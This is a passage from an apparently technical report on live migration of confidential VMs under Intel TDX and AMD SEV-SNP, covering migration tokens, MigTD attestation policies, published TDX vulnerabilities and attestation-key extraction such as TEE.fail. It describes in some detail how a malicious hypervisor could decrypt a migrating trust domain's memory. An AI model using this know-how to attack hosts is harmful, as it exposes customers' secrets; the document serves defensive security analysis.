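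Host A's module also exports the state that can change while a TD runs, including the TD's clock, the registers of each virtual processor, and the measurement registers that software inside the TD can extend. Host B's module calculates a new clock offset so that the TD's time never runs backward. Under SEV-SNP, the migration agent has to make this adjustment.

The hypervisor now asks host A's module for a start token. The module creates one only if no dirty pages remain. After that, the TD cannot run on host A unless host B sends back a valid abort token. The start token also serves as the last epoch token, so host B's module can check that every earlier bundle has arrived. It also checks that it has imported all the required state.

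The hypervisor can send any remaining pages after the start token, in any order, because they can no longer change on host A. Host B's module accepts them only at addresses that are still empty, so they cannot overwrite anything. It also rejects bundles that host A exported before the start token.

Finally, the hypervisor on host B commits the migration, and the TD starts running there. The hypervisor can wait until all the memory has arrived, or commit earlier and transfer the rest while the TD runs (post-copy). If the hypervisor never delivers a page, the TD stops when it tries to use that page. Intel treats this as a denial of service, which TDX does not aim to prevent.

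Cold migration uses the same functions, but the hypervisor pauses the TD before it exports any memory.

Intel gives no measured downtime for live migration but expects it to be typically shorter than the TCP timeout. The pause depends largely on how many changed pages the hypervisor must resend. Resending one gigabyte would take about a third of a second over a 25-gigabit-per-second link, plus time for encryption, the processor state and the tokens. The hypervisor could shorten the pause by not exporting the busiest pages until after the start token, since only pages it has already sent can count as dirty. The TD would then run slowly on host B until those pages arrived through post-copy.

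### What happens when a migration fails

Intel allows the TD to run on host A or host B, but never on both, even if an error interrupts the migration. The tokens enforce this without either module relying on a hypervisor's report about the other host.

If the network fails while the hypervisor is still copying memory, before host A's module has created a start token, the hypervisor on host A can abort the migration without confirmation from host B, because the copy on B cannot run without that token. The TD keeps running on host A, or resumes there if the hypervisor had already paused it.

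A malicious hypervisor that kept the incomplete copy on host B and began a second migration could not use the new start token on the old copy. Each session needs new keys, so the old copy's key would not verify the new token.

Once the start token exists, host A cannot resume the TD without an abort token from host B, since host B might already have enough to run it. If host B hits an error while importing the remaining pages, its hypervisor requests an abort from its module. The module puts its copy of the TD into the failed state, from which it can never run, and creates an abort token with the backward key. Host A's module verifies this token and lets the TD run again.

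If host B loses power at this point instead, the TD is probably lost. Host B's module can no longer create an abort token, and without one host A's module keeps the TD paused. Host A may still have all the memory and processor state, but its hypervisor can only delete them. The company would then have to restart the model server in a new TD and have its key server release the weights key to it. In the design by Clark and colleagues, a crash of host B before the handover would have left a usable VM on host A. TDX can't offer this, because a malicious hypervisor could claim that host B had crashed while the TD was running there.

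After the commitment, host B's module no longer creates abort tokens, so the TD can never resume on host A, even if host B crashes a minute later. The copy on host A is out of date by then, because the server may have answered requests and changed its memory on host B.

An error can also occur after the commitment if the hypervisor is using post-copy. If a page fails to import, host B's module ends the import but lets the TD keep running. Any pages that have not arrived are then unavailable, and the TD will stop if it needs one. The operator can avoid this risk by importing all the memory before committing, but this makes the pause longer.

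### The state of the software in 2026

The interface for TDX migration is more mature than the open-source software that would have to use it. Intel's documentation page lists the migration architecture specification as baselined, meaning it has passed the draft stage, and shows an update in June 2026. That month, Intel (2026) also published a separate reference for the migration functions, *TD Migration Architecture Application Binary Interface (ABI) Reference Specification*.

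In September 2025, Intel still labeled non-blocking export as unreleased and subject to change. The draft of the next architecture revision, which Intel (2026) circulated in April, covers both export methods. Intel does not state on its documentation page whether non-blocking export has since become available, so operators should check that their version of the module supports it.

Intel also publishes a reference MigTD, written in Rust. As of October 2025, Intel described it in the instructions as sample code to show the concept. In the examples, it runs with 32 megabytes of memory and one virtual processor. It comes with unit tests and with fuzzing tests, which feed it malformed input to find bugs.

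The reference MigTD needs versions of KVM and QEMU that support TDX 1.5. The example commands use QEMU settings to bind a MigTD to a TD and start the key exchange, but the instructions do not name a QEMU release that has these settings. The two MigTDs must connect within eight seconds, and the operator cannot change this limit. The instructions end at the key exchange, after which KVM and QEMU would still have to export the TD's memory and state, send them to the other host and import them there.

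In 2026, Linux developers were still working on the simpler task of moving a TD within a single host, which does not require sending memory over a network. Afranji (2025) proposed code for this in the patch series *Add TDX intra-host migration support*. The patches were posted as a request for comments, which developers use to discuss code that is not yet ready to be merged into Linux. They depended on another proposal for guest_memfd, the structure that was also an obstacle to AMD's mirror VMs.

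In March 2026, the kernel developer Sean Christopherson told others not to review these patches because the next version should change significantly (Annapurve, 2026). If Linux could not yet move a TD within one host, it probably could not move one between hosts either. Operators would then have to restart a TD on the new host, as with SEV-SNP, unless they had written the missing parts themselves.

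Intel may also replace the MigTD. The draft *TDX Module Extension for Pre-Migration* (Intel, 2025) would move the key exchange and the enforcement of the migration policy into an extension of the TDX module. The hypervisor would request this feature when it initializes the module and give the module extra memory for it. Neither the hypervisor nor the TDs could access the extension directly.

Intel has not committed to turning this draft into a product, and its documentation page still lists the draft as open for community review. With the change, operators would not have to run a MigTD on every host, and customers would not have to examine a separate program that handles both session keys. But anyone can write a MigTD, while the extension would be part of Intel's own module, so customers and cloud companies would depend on Intel for the code that decides whether host B is acceptable.

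## Whether the destination is attested again, and by whom

The migration software on host A (a MigTD under TDX, a migration agent under SEV-SNP) can check host B before the move and withhold the keys if the check fails. The relying party can check host B after the move by asking the VM for a new report. Only a check before the move can keep the model's weights off a bad host, but the company that owns the weights doesn't carry out that check and may never see the result.

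### How two MigTDs check each other

A server usually proves its identity with a private key that its operator installed beforehand. This method suits a MigTD poorly because a MigTD must keep its secrets from the operator's hypervisor. Intel's *Trust Domain Extension (TDX) Migration TD Design Guide* (2023) therefore has the MigTD use remote-attestation TLS, a variant of the protocol that secures websites.

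Each MigTD generates a key pair and gets a quote containing a hash of the public key. It puts the quote and the public key into a certificate and sends the certificate to the other MigTD, which verifies the quote's signatures, consults a list of revoked certificates, and checks that the hash in the quote matches the public key. The rest of the handshake proves that the sender has the matching private key, so a malicious hypervisor that copies the quote can't complete the handshake.

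Intel recommends that the certificate be valid from 1970 to 9999, so its dates don't protect against old quotes. However, an attacker who replays an old quote still needs the private key that went with it.

A valid quote proves only that some trust domain is running on a genuine TDX host. The host's firmware could be badly outdated, or an attacker could have written the trust domain. Once the connection is up, each MigTD therefore compares the contents of the other's quote with its migration policy, and sends its session key only if the policy allows the move. Intel's sample MigTD returns error code 8 to the hypervisor if the peer fails this check.

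In Intel's April 2026 draft, the hypervisor creates the MigTD as a non-migratable trust domain. If it could migrate, a MigTD could get a quote on a patched host and then take the private key to an unpatched one.

### What the policy can require

Intel's design guide leaves most of the policy to the cloud company. Intel sets the compatibility rules, such as which versions of the migration protocol work together. The cloud company decides which firmware is acceptable and which other MigTDs its own can work with, and it can add further conditions. A customer can only inspect the policy and accept or reject it, unless the cloud company agrees to run a MigTD the customer supplies.

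Intel suggests that the destination's firmware must be at least as secure as the source's if both hosts are the same type of platform, and up to date if they are different types. Two rules are needed because an SVN of 8 on one processor model may not mean the same as an SVN of 8 on another. A policy can also set conditions for the quoting software, the TDX module, and the other MigTD's code and settings.

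The sample MigTD's default production policy lists processor families with security levels from Intel's online service. An operator can supply a different policy file when building the MigTD. One of the example build commands in Intel's instructions includes an option named "test_disable_ra_and_accept_all". Judging by the name, it turns off remote attestation and makes the MigTD accept any peer, which would be unsafe in production. A customer has to rely on the MigTD's measurement to rule out such a build.

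### How the policy gets into the customer's report

TDX measures a MigTD like any other trust domain. The operator can configure the policy after the launch measurement is final, so Intel expects the MigTD to record the policy in a runtime measurement register. When the hypervisor binds the MigTD to the model server's trust domain, the TDX module hashes fields from the MigTD's report and includes the result, the service TD hash, in the model server's reports.

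The key server can therefore check the MigTD without contacting it, if it has the expected hash. For the sample MigTD, a customer can rebuild the program from source and calculate the hash with Intel's tool. The build gives identical results only with the same user name and source path, so Intel supplies a build container. The customer also needs a copy of the policy file, because nobody can read the policy from a hash.

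The hypervisor chooses which fields the hash covers. Intel's June 2026 reference lists 17 fields that the hypervisor can leave out, including the launch measurement and all four runtime registers, and the module uses zeros in their place. One legitimate use would be to leave out the exact measurement of the MigTD's code but keep the signer's identity, so that an operator could update the MigTD without changing the hash. Customers would then have to trust the signer instead of a particular program.

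Leaving out the register that contains the policy is more serious, because the hash would then be the same for any policy. A key server would find a mismatch if it calculated the expected hash from the real policy, but might not if it accepted whatever hash the cloud company publishes.

Keeping the policy in the hash also has a drawback. Intel puts the list of revoked certificates in the policy data, so each time it revokes one, the operator has to update the policy. This changes the hash, and every customer then has to approve the new value. An operator might leave an old list in place to avoid this, and its MigTDs would keep accepting revoked certificates.

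### Intel's argument that one attestation is enough

Intel states in the April 2026 draft that there is "no requirement to re-attest" a trust domain after migration. The MigTD on host A builds trust with the MigTDs on other hosts and, through them, with those hosts. The trust domain's TCB therefore effectively extends to the whole pool of hosts, even while the trust domain is on host A. Every report contains a measurement of the MigTD and its policy, so a customer who accepts the first report also accepts the pool.

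This requires more of customers than it may seem to, because at 09:00 the key server has to decide whether every host that the policy allows is safe enough for the weights, not just host A. Those hosts include ones that the operator hasn't bought yet.

### Three hosts and two policies

Suppose a pool has three hosts of the same type that differ only in the SVN of their TDX modules. Host A has version 7, host B has 8 and host C has 5. Version 6 fixed a flaw that let a hypervisor read a trust domain's memory. The model server starts on host A, and its key server requires at least version 6.

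A strict policy requires the destination's security version number (SVN) to be at least as high as the source's. A loose policy accepts any host with an SVN of 5 or higher, because the operator wrote it before Intel found the flaw and never updated it.

| Move | Strict policy | Loose policy |
|---|---|---|
| A (7) to B (8) | Allowed | Allowed |
| A (7) to C (5) | Refused | Allowed |
| B (8) to A (7) | Refused | Allowed |
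| B (8) to C (5) | Refused | Allowed |

If every host applies the strict policy, the SVN can only stay the same or rise with each move. The report from host A then guarantees at least version 7 on every later host, and Intel's argument holds. The operator loses some flexibility because a server that has moved to B can't return to A until A is patched. Real hosts also have many version numbers, including 16 TDX component levels. If A had newer microcode and B had a newer module, a policy that compared every component would block moves in both directions.

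Under the loose policy, the report from host A still shows version 7 and passes the key server's minimum. A minute later, the operator can move the VM to host C, where the hypervisor can read the weights. Intel could fairly reply that the report also included a measurement of the loose policy, so the key server should have used the policy's lower number, 5, and refused to send the key.

Mixing the policies can also let a server launched under the strict policy end up on the flawed host. Suppose host A has the strict policy and host B the loose one. A's MigTD approves the move to B, which has a higher SVN. B's MigTD then applies its own policy and approves a move to C, the flawed host.

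Intel's policy format can remedy this by requiring that the other MigTD's policy be identical. The key server needs to check for this condition as well as the version rule, because without it a strict policy on host A restricts only the next migration.

Neither policy helps if someone discovers a new flaw later. Suppose Intel announces at noon that version 7 is also vulnerable and that version 8 fixes it. The strict policy lets the server stay on A indefinitely or move to another host with version 7. Intel's argument covers which hosts a trust domain can reach, but it can't establish that those hosts will remain safe. For a job that runs for months, a new flaw may well be the greater risk.

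### What a TDX report reveals after a move

A relying party can still ask for a new report, which will contain the current host's CPU and TDX module versions. If host B has older firmware than the key server allows, the key server can detect this and refuse to send any more secrets.

It is harder to tell whether the trust domain has moved at all, because a move doesn't change the migratable attribute, the launch measurement or the runtime registers.

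The module on host B recalculates the service TD hash at the start of the import, using the MigTD there, instead of receiving the old value through migration. In a uniform pool, where every host runs the same MigTD with the same policy, the result may well be identical. It can also differ for harmless reasons, since a MigTD may record details of its own platform in a register that the hash covers. A relying party therefore can't treat an unchanged hash as proof that the trust domain has stayed on the same host, or a changed one as proof of an attack.

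If hosts A and B have the same versions, all the fields in the two reports could match. But the certificates behind a quote's signature generally belong to one platform, so a key server that kept the certificates from 09:00 could compare them with the new ones.

Intel's June 2026 reference also defines a longer record with some history. It contains the CPU and TDX module versions from when the hypervisor first initialized the trust domain, along with the processor model. It also contains the MigTD's hash at the end of the launch, its current hash, and a list of the fields left out of each hash. With this record, a key server could detect that a trust domain now on patched host B had started on a vulnerable host.

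The record covers only the initial and current versions, so a server that starts on A, moves to C and comes back has the same record as one that never left. A malicious operator could therefore use the same trick as under SEV-SNP, bringing the server back to a good host only for its reports. Intel has reserved 48 bytes for a "cascading hash of Audit Log", which might later cover the hosts in between, but the field is currently zero.

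### What an SEV-SNP report reveals after a move

AMD's reports make a move easier to detect but preserve less of the VM's history. According to AMD's firmware specification, the report contains the launch policy, which includes a migration agent bit, and the agent's report ID.

This ID is not a measurement of the agent's code, so the key server must obtain the agent's own report, check that the IDs match, and examine the agent's launch measurement. After a move to host B, the field contains the ID of B's agent, so the key server needs that agent's report too. Under TDX, a customer can approve one hash for an entire uniform pool.

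The chip identifier and the VM's report ID also change in an ordinary import, so a key server that kept the report from 09:00 can detect the move even if the hosts mask their chip identifiers.

An import resets the launch TCB version, so it is not equivalent to Intel's initial versions. After the import, all four sets of versions in the report describe host B, and the key server can get host A's versions only from an earlier report.

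| | TDX | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to move | Migratable attribute | Launch policy bit allowing an agent |
| Software that approves the destination | Hash of the current host's MigTD, usually including its policy | Report ID of the current host's agent |
| Current firmware versions | Those of the current host | Those of the current host |
| Versions on the first host | In Intel's longer record | Lost after an import |
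| Hosts in between | Not recorded | Not recorded |

### A policy fixed for the life of the trust domain

Each MigTD has its own policy, so a trust domain can come under a new policy every time it moves. Intel's November 2025 draft of the extension that would replace the MigTD attaches the policy to the trust domain instead.

Before the launch measurement is final, the hypervisor writes a SHA-384 hash of the policy into the trust domain's settings. The TDX module then rejects any change to it. The hash becomes part of the trust domain's attestation information, so the key server can detect whether the hypervisor set the wrong policy.

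To prepare a migration, the hypervisor on host A gives its module the full text of the policy. The module hashes the text and stops if the result differs from the stored value. The extensions on the two hosts then exchange quotes, check the policy and pass on the session keys. This would solve the problem with the mixed pool above, because host B could not substitute a looser policy for the next move.

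The drawback is that nobody can tighten the policy either. If the policy accepts version 7 and Intel later finds a flaw in that version, the owner has to start a new trust domain to require version 8. Requiring the destination to be at least as new as the source would stay useful longer than a fixed minimum, but it wouldn't remove a vulnerable host from the pool.

Intel's June 2026 reference develops the idea under the name Migration Setup and still marks it as unreleased. The hypervisor on either host can now supply an additional policy for its platform. An operator might be able to use this to exclude hosts with new flaws, but the owner would have to trust the operator to do it. Intel has not settled the details in that document, which has a broken cross-reference where the policy definitions should be.

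For the existing design, the same reference lists functions for binding a running trust domain to a different MigTD and for approving the change. These could let an operator introduce a stricter policy without a restart. They would also allow the software in charge of migration to change while the trust domain stayed on the same host, which is presumably why Intel's longer record has both an initial and a current MigTD hash.

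### Replacing the TDX module without moving anything

The report from 09:00 can go out of date even if the model server never leaves host A. The *TDX Module Base Architecture Specification* (Intel, 2025) describes how an operator can replace the TDX module while keeping existing trust domains.

The hypervisor makes sure no processor is running the module, then signals the module to shut down. The old module writes the state its successor will need to protected memory. A separate Intel loader installs the new module, and the hypervisor initializes it on every processor. The new module then reads the saved state and takes over. The trust domains' memory and most of the records about them stay in place, so the update avoids the long copying that a migration requires.

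The two modules must both support the format of the saved data. Each has a handoff version, separate from its SVN, that describes this format. A newer module can often read an older format, and some modules can also write one, so the format rules sometimes allow an operator to return to an earlier module. This alone doesn't show that an operator can bring back a vulnerable module, because the loader may have its own rules about security versions.

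If the new module can't use the saved state, the hypervisor can try another module. It can also start the new one from scratch, but then every trust domain on the host is lost.

A module update can also disrupt a migration if it interrupts the export or import of a trust domain's settings or processor state, because the new module may be unable to continue the unfinished encryption. Intel lets the hypervisor either postpone the update or detect the problem afterwards, then abort and restart the migration.

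If an update raises the SVN, the draft extension restarts the preparation of any migration in progress, and the hosts repeat the checks from the beginning. The latest edition of the base specification, dated November (Intel, 2026), still lists updating as one way to replace a module.

Such an update affects the key server in much the same way as a move to a host with a different module. New reports contain the new version but the stored report still describes the old one, and this can happen even if migration is forbidden.

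### When a flaw forces a TCB recovery

A TCB recovery fixes a flaw in the TCB and raises the SVN. Intel distinguishes three levels of disruption, depending on where the flaw is. The operator can update the attestation software while the host runs, though a new version of one component also requires a new certificate. The operator can also replace the TDX module without rebooting. Fixes to microcode and other processor-level code take effect only after the whole platform restarts.

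Migration is most useful for processor-level fixes. The operator patches and restarts an empty host, B, moves the model server from A to B, and then patches A. Both the strict and the loose policy allow this move.

However, the migration will fail if B's policy requires every peer to be fully up to date. The two MigTDs check each other, so B will refuse to receive a trust domain from A, which is outdated. The model server then stays on the vulnerable host until someone shuts the server down. A policy for TCB recovery has to allow some outdated hosts as sources but not as destinations.

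Moving to B doesn't undo an earlier attack on A. If the flaw allowed it, the operator of host A may have copied the weights or changed the server's code in memory. The changed code would move to B with everything else, and the launch measurement would stay the same. The only suspicious thing in a new report from B would be the old initial versions in Intel's longer record.

After a serious flaw, the owner should start a new trust domain on a patched host rather than rely on the one that moved. A key server with Intel's longer record could enforce this by rejecting any trust domain whose initial versions are too old. For SEV-SNP, the server would have to keep its own records of where each VM started. Neither method would protect secrets that had already leaked, so the owner would also need to replace any keys that had been in memory.

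One vulnerable host can endanger the others. If a flaw lets an attacker extract the keys that sign quotes, the attacker can impersonate a MigTD, much as the stolen chip keys let an attacker impersonate a destination under the original SEV. The attack works even against a fully patched host, as long as that host's policy still accepts the vulnerable version and the attacker's certificate. The operator therefore has to update the policy on every host in the pool, as well as the firmware on the affected ones.

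### What the owner can do

Nothing tells the software inside a trust domain that it has moved to another host, so it doesn't know when to request a new check. Ordinary migration under SEV-SNP doesn't need the VM's help either. The owner has to choose a defense that doesn't depend on the VM knowing it has moved.

The simplest choice is to forbid migration. Under TDX, the key server refuses to send the weights key to any trust domain with the migratable attribute. Under SEV-SNP, it withholds the key from any VM whose policy allows a migration agent. The owner of an SEV-SNP VM also has to make sure that the VM's privileged software never exports the VM, since AMD's detailed rules seem to allow export without an agent.

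If the owner forbids migration, the VM is interrupted whenever the operator needs to reboot the host. The server has to start again elsewhere, pass attestation and reload its weights, and it loses any requests in progress. This may be acceptable for a service with several copies running, but a long computation that can't save its progress could lose a lot of work. The owner also remains exposed to new flaws on the original host and to firmware updates made while the VM is running.

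An owner who needs uninterrupted service can accept a pool, as Intel intends. The key server then checks the MigTD's hash and sends secrets only if the owner has approved the corresponding policy. This takes more work than comparing a few version numbers, because someone has to read the policy, confirm that it also binds later hosts, verify the MigTD's code, and repeat these checks whenever the operator changes the policy or the code. With SEV-SNP, the owner has to examine the agent's rules instead, and AMD doesn't define a common format for them.

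The approval still covers hosts that the owner has never examined. A new flaw in an accepted version can expose the weights even when the host complies with the policy. A policy based on firmware versions also does not restrict which building or country the server is in.

A relying party can also demand a new report every time the VM connects to it. This adds little work, because the VM has to open a secure connection anyway and can include the report while doing so. But live migration is designed to keep existing connections open. A VM that connected to the key server at 09:00 could still be using the same connection at 11:00, so a migration between those times wouldn't trigger a new check.

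The key server can partly close this gap by ending connections after a fixed time. If it ends them every ten minutes, an honest operator's move to a bad host will go unnoticed for at most about ten minutes. Shorter intervals mean more reports to produce and check, and they don't stop a malicious operator, who can see when connections open and return the VM to a good host for each check.

The owner can withhold secrets until the VM's current host has passed a check. For example, a key server might issue a key for one batch of data at a time and require a new attestation report before each key. Moving the VM to a bad host would then expose the current batch but not later ones, unless the operator moves the VM back for each check. This scheme adds delay, and the work stops if the key server goes down.

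This works poorly for the model server, which needs its weights in memory for every request. Deleting the weights key after an hour would achieve little if the decrypted weights remained. It works better for secrets that the VM uses only occasionally. A signing key could stay on the key server, which would sign individual messages after checking a recent report.

To protect secrets already in memory, the owner would have to take part in the check before the move. Under Intel's guide, cloud companies can add their own conditions to the migration policy, so a MigTD could in principle wait for the key server's approval before it sends a session key. An SEV-SNP agent could do the same before it releases the VM's state. The operator would have to agree to run such software, and an offline key server could block urgent maintenance. The owner could at least refuse a host before the weights reached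 it, though someone could still find a flaw in host B's firmware after the key server had approved it.

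## Flaws that security reviews found in TDX migration

A migration policy can exclude hosts only for known flaws. Two joint reviews found new flaws in TDX 1.5, the version that introduced live migration. Microsoft and Intel published the first in 2024, and Google and Intel published the second in February 2026. The worst flaw in the second review let a hypervisor read a migrating trust domain's memory even if the owner, the MigTDs and the policy had all worked as intended.

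### Forged reports and swapped MigTDs

*Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes four months of work that ended with two weeks on site. The Microsoft researchers wrote an emulator that runs the TDX module on an ordinary Windows machine, so they could test ideas without TDX hardware. They examined 29 possible lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities, four of them in migration.

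The first flaw came from a circular dependency. A relying party trusts a MigTD because its hash appears in the trust domain's attestation data, but during migration only the MigTD's session keys protected that data. A malicious hypervisor could migrate its own trust domain using a MigTD written to leak its keys, and rewrite the attestation data in transit. The migrated trust domain could then obtain validly signed reports containing the launch measurement of someone else's software.

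This flaw could have let an attacker's trust domain pass as the model server in the example and receive the weights key from the key server. Forbidding migration would not have protected the company, because the import function did not check that an arriving trust domain was migratable. The attacker could therefore remove that attribute along with everything else that looked wrong. The attack did not need a second host, since the export and import could take place on the same one.

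Intel fixed this by having the module on host B calculate the MigTD's hash from the MigTD that the hypervisor bound there before the import, instead of accepting the hash from the incoming data. A malicious MigTD at the destination therefore shows up in the report, and a legitimate one won't exchange keys with a malicious source. Intel also made the import function reject any trust domain that isn't migratable.

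Two more vulnerabilities involved a feature for reattaching a MigTD whose measurements had changed since it was first bound. The module recognized the MigTD by an identity number, which an attacker could forge through migration. The attacker could attach a malicious MigTD to a trust domain that had already passed attestation and received its secrets, then migrate the domain and decrypt its memory. The domain's reports would still have shown the original MigTD's hash. Intel removed the feature, but the rebinding functions in its June 2026 reference would restore something similar, so reviewers should probably examine this part of the design again.

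The fourth vulnerability was that the module failed to check several imported values. For example, one value should have been a number from 0 to 3, and a larger one made the module access memory outside its own tables. Intel added the missing checks. This flaw scored 7.9 on the 0-to-10 CVSS severity scale, while the other three scored 6.0.

### What Google examined

Valamehr (2026) reports in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* that Google's engineers spent five months on their review in 2025, while Intel gave technical guidance and passed the findings to the teams responsible. The engineers concentrated on live migration and on a feature for running nested VMs inside a trust domain. Swidowski and colleagues count 34,862 lines of code that Intel had added to the module since TDX 1.0. Of these, 8,034 define trust domain settings, processor features and the state tables that migration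 needs.

The reviewers read the code by hand and built a toolkit for calling the module's functions on a real server. Two standard code-analysis programs found little. Google's language model Gemini was more useful, especially for speculative-execution flaws, in which the processor executes code before a safety check finishes and leaves traces of secret data in its cache. Gemini examined 97 functions in about five hours and produced around 200 reports. Almost half were duplicates and many others were wrong. The reviewers spent three days narrowing the reports to 16 suspicious code patterns. Intel had already fixed nine. Five were new and led to three of the review's five vulnerabilities.

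The reviewers left out the MigTD because it was not yet ready, and they had no source code for MCHECK, the Intel program that checks a server's configuration. The 2024 review did not cover either program, which is a sizable gap given how much depends on the MigTD.

| Vulnerability | Score | What went wrong | Part of migration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30513 | 7.9 | The host could make an arriving trust domain debuggable | Yes, the import of settings |
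| CVE-2025-32007 | 4.4 | The module read past the end of a buffer | Yes, the import of settings and processor state |
| CVE-2025-27940 | 4.1 | A speculative read went past the end of a table | Yes, the binding of a MigTD |
| CVE-2025-27572 | 4.1 | A speculative read went past the end of a table | No, the handling of certain processor registers |
| CVE-2025-32467 | 4.1 | A speculative read used an uninitialized pointer | No, the release of encryption key slots |

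Swidowski and colleagues describe 11 further bugs that Intel did not classify as vulnerabilities. Valamehr gives a figure of 35, which also includes weaknesses and suggestions for improvement.

### How a setting changed after the check

The debug attribute gives the hypervisor full access to a trust domain's memory and processor state. It is useful for testing, but no key server should send secrets to a trust domain with this attribute. A trust domain can't be both migratable and debuggable, and the module on host B checks this when the attributes arrive.

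The hypervisor on host B can fill an empty trust domain either by initializing it with new settings or by importing the settings of an existing one. An import takes long enough that the module may pause it to let the processor do other work. CVE-2025-30513 arose because the module still treated the trust domain as uninitialized during this pause. Only the migration functions checked the module's record of the unfinished import, so the ordinary initialization function did not detect it.

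A malicious hypervisor could therefore run the ordinary initialization in the middle of an import and replace the attributes the module had just checked. The module did not check them again when the import resumed. The trust domain was now debuggable, so the hypervisor could read its session key and use it to decrypt everything host A sent and alter the data before importing it.

The check that Intel had added after the 2024 review did not prevent the attack, because the attributes were correct when it ran. Swidowski and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a real server and extracted the key. The initialization also reset the arriving trust domain's number of virtual processors to zero, so host B could not import their state. This limited what an attacker could do with that trust domain, but the attacker could still build another one from the decrypted data.

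Intel's fix adds a state that the module assigns to a trust domain when an import begins. From then on, the module blocks ordinary initialization of that domain.

### Why a correct attestation gave no protection

Suppose the model server from the example runs under TDX and host B's hypervisor is malicious. At 09:00, the key server receives a report from host A showing the right software, no debug attribute and an approved MigTD with a strict policy. The report is accurate, so the key server sends the weights key.

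Shortly before 11:00, the two MigTDs check each other. Host B is a genuine TDX server with the latest module, and its MigTD is the approved one. The policy allows the move because the latest production release still has the flaw and nobody has published it. The MigTDs exchange session keys correctly. The hypervisor on host B changes the attribute only after this exchange, and it can then decrypt data that includes the model's weights.

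A new report would have come too late, and it might not have shown anything wrong. The attacker could collect the memory and then let the migration fail. The model server would resume on host A with its original attributes, and its next report would look the same as the one from 09:00. Host A's operator would have a record of the failed migration, but migrations can also fail for harmless reasons.

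The attack could be even simpler if the hypervisor on host A was malicious. Swidowski and colleagues used one server as both source and destination, with a single MigTD serving both sides. The hypervisor starts a migration and never finishes it. The model server keeps running, and the hypervisor can export and read its memory at any time. A rule that the destination must be at least as new as the source would not have helped, because both were the same server.

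Intel's argument that one attestation is enough depends on the policy admitting only safe hosts. In this attack, the owner would have lost the weights even if the policy had met every standard available in the summer of 2025. The owner could have prevented the attack by forbidding migration, because a hypervisor can't make a trust domain migratable after launch.

### The smaller flaws

CVE-2025-32007 was in the code that reads imported settings and processor state. This data arrives as a list of entries with a stated length. The module subtracted from the remaining length without checking that enough was left, so the result could wrap around from nearly zero to almost four billion. The module then read up to 8 kilobytes beyond the list, from its own working memory.

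An attacker needed both a malicious hypervisor and a malicious MigTD, because the module accepts only data encrypted with the session key. The leak revealed where the module's code and data were located and a secret value that helps detect memory corruption. Both would help someone exploit another flaw, but the leak did not directly expose a customer's memory. Intel fixed the flaw by moving the unchecked subtraction before the loop that reads the values, so the subtraction runs only once.

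Forbidding migration did not protect an owner from this flaw, because an attacker could use their own trust domain to attack the module that protected everyone else's. Swidowski and colleagues therefore recommend switches that turn off migration for an entire host and appear in attestation reports. The migration code is currently available on every host that runs TDX 1.5, even if nobody there uses it.

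Four of the 11 other bugs were also in code that imports or exports a trust domain's state. One was a length error similar to CVE-2025-32007. Another let an attacker leave out settings that the module required, which could shut down TDX on the host. Intel did not count this as a vulnerability because it affects only availability. The other two were a harmless read past the end of a table and a missing address check that the module makes up for later.

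Most of the flaws in the import code, including those from 2024, required the attacker to supply the MigTD. Intel's proposal to move the MigTD's work into its own module extension would probably have stopped these attacks, although neither review tested that design. The change would not have stopped CVE-2025-30513, which an attacker could exploit even with a MigTD that was not malicious.

The reviewers also checked for two problems and found neither. Moving a trust domain to a host with a different processor did not weaken its security by changing the processor features visible to it. Nor could a hypervisor export the same page repeatedly and learn from the encrypted copies whether its contents had changed, because the module's counter makes every copy look different. The reviewers roughly estimated that an attacker would need more than 2,000 years to make the counter repeat.

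### Patches and advice

Intel (2026) published its advisory on February 10, the same day as the review. It lists module versions up to 1.5.20 as affected on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with E-cores. For other Xeon 6 processors, it lists versions up to 2.0.12. Swidowski and colleagues give the first fixed versions as 1.5.24 or 1.5.25, depending on the platform, and 2.0.14. The advisory also includes a sixth vulnerability, found by Intel's staff, that could make a host unavailable.

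Cloud companies received the fixes between September and December 2025. Intel delayed publication so that these companies could test the new module and customers could prepare their attestation policies. It planned to start the TCB recovery only after publication. Until then, a key server that relied on Intel's rating of a host presumably would not have rejected it for lacking the fixes.

According to Swidowski and colleagues, CVE-2025-30513 did not expose any Google customers because Google had never enabled live migration for trust domains in production. Customers can confirm this by checking the migratable attribute in their own reports. Google found no evidence that the other four vulnerabilities had been exploited against its customers, but this is weaker evidence than for CVE-2025-30513 because such attacks may leave few traces. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* state that Google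 has applied all relevant fixes to its servers and that customers don't need to do anything.

Swidowski and colleagues advised customers to make sure migration was disabled until the fix was fully deployed. After that, customers should check that the migration policy requires an SVN high enough to keep out unpatched hosts.

### Stolen attestation keys

The flaws above were in software, and Intel could patch them. Researchers have also extracted keys used to authenticate attestation reports, which raises the question of whether an attacker could use one to pose as host B.

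The best-known attack is TEE.fail, from October 2025. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets the attacker record the encrypted data passing through. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) built one for under $1,000 with secondhand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attacker must also control the server's operating system. The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail was the first such attack on DDR5, the current generation of server memory. Two attacks published a few weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on the older DDR4.

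TEE.fail works because current server processors encrypt memory deterministically. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted data until the key changes. Chuang and colleagues made a table of the encrypted values that appear while Intel's attestation software signs, then matched their recordings against the table. They could work out the server's attestation key from a single signature. The server was fully patched, and Intel's service rated it "UpToDate". With the key, they could sign quotes with any contents they chose, on a machine without TDX protection.

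Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys belonging to software inside a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. This is a serious breach, but it does not let an attacker forge AMD's reports. A later attack by Shen and Qin, described in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), does let an attacker forge them. It extracted the root secret of EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP, and required control of the host and its firmware but no physical access.

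AMD's version-specific signing keys don't help here, because they all derive from the root secret, so anyone with that secret can calculate the key for every version. Shen and Qin's result therefore means that Milan, at least, has the same weakness that Buhren and colleagues exploited in the original SEV. They did not show that the attack works on later generations.

### Could a stolen key create a false destination?

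It probably could. Nobody in these studies tried it against a migration, so what follows is an inference from how the checks work.

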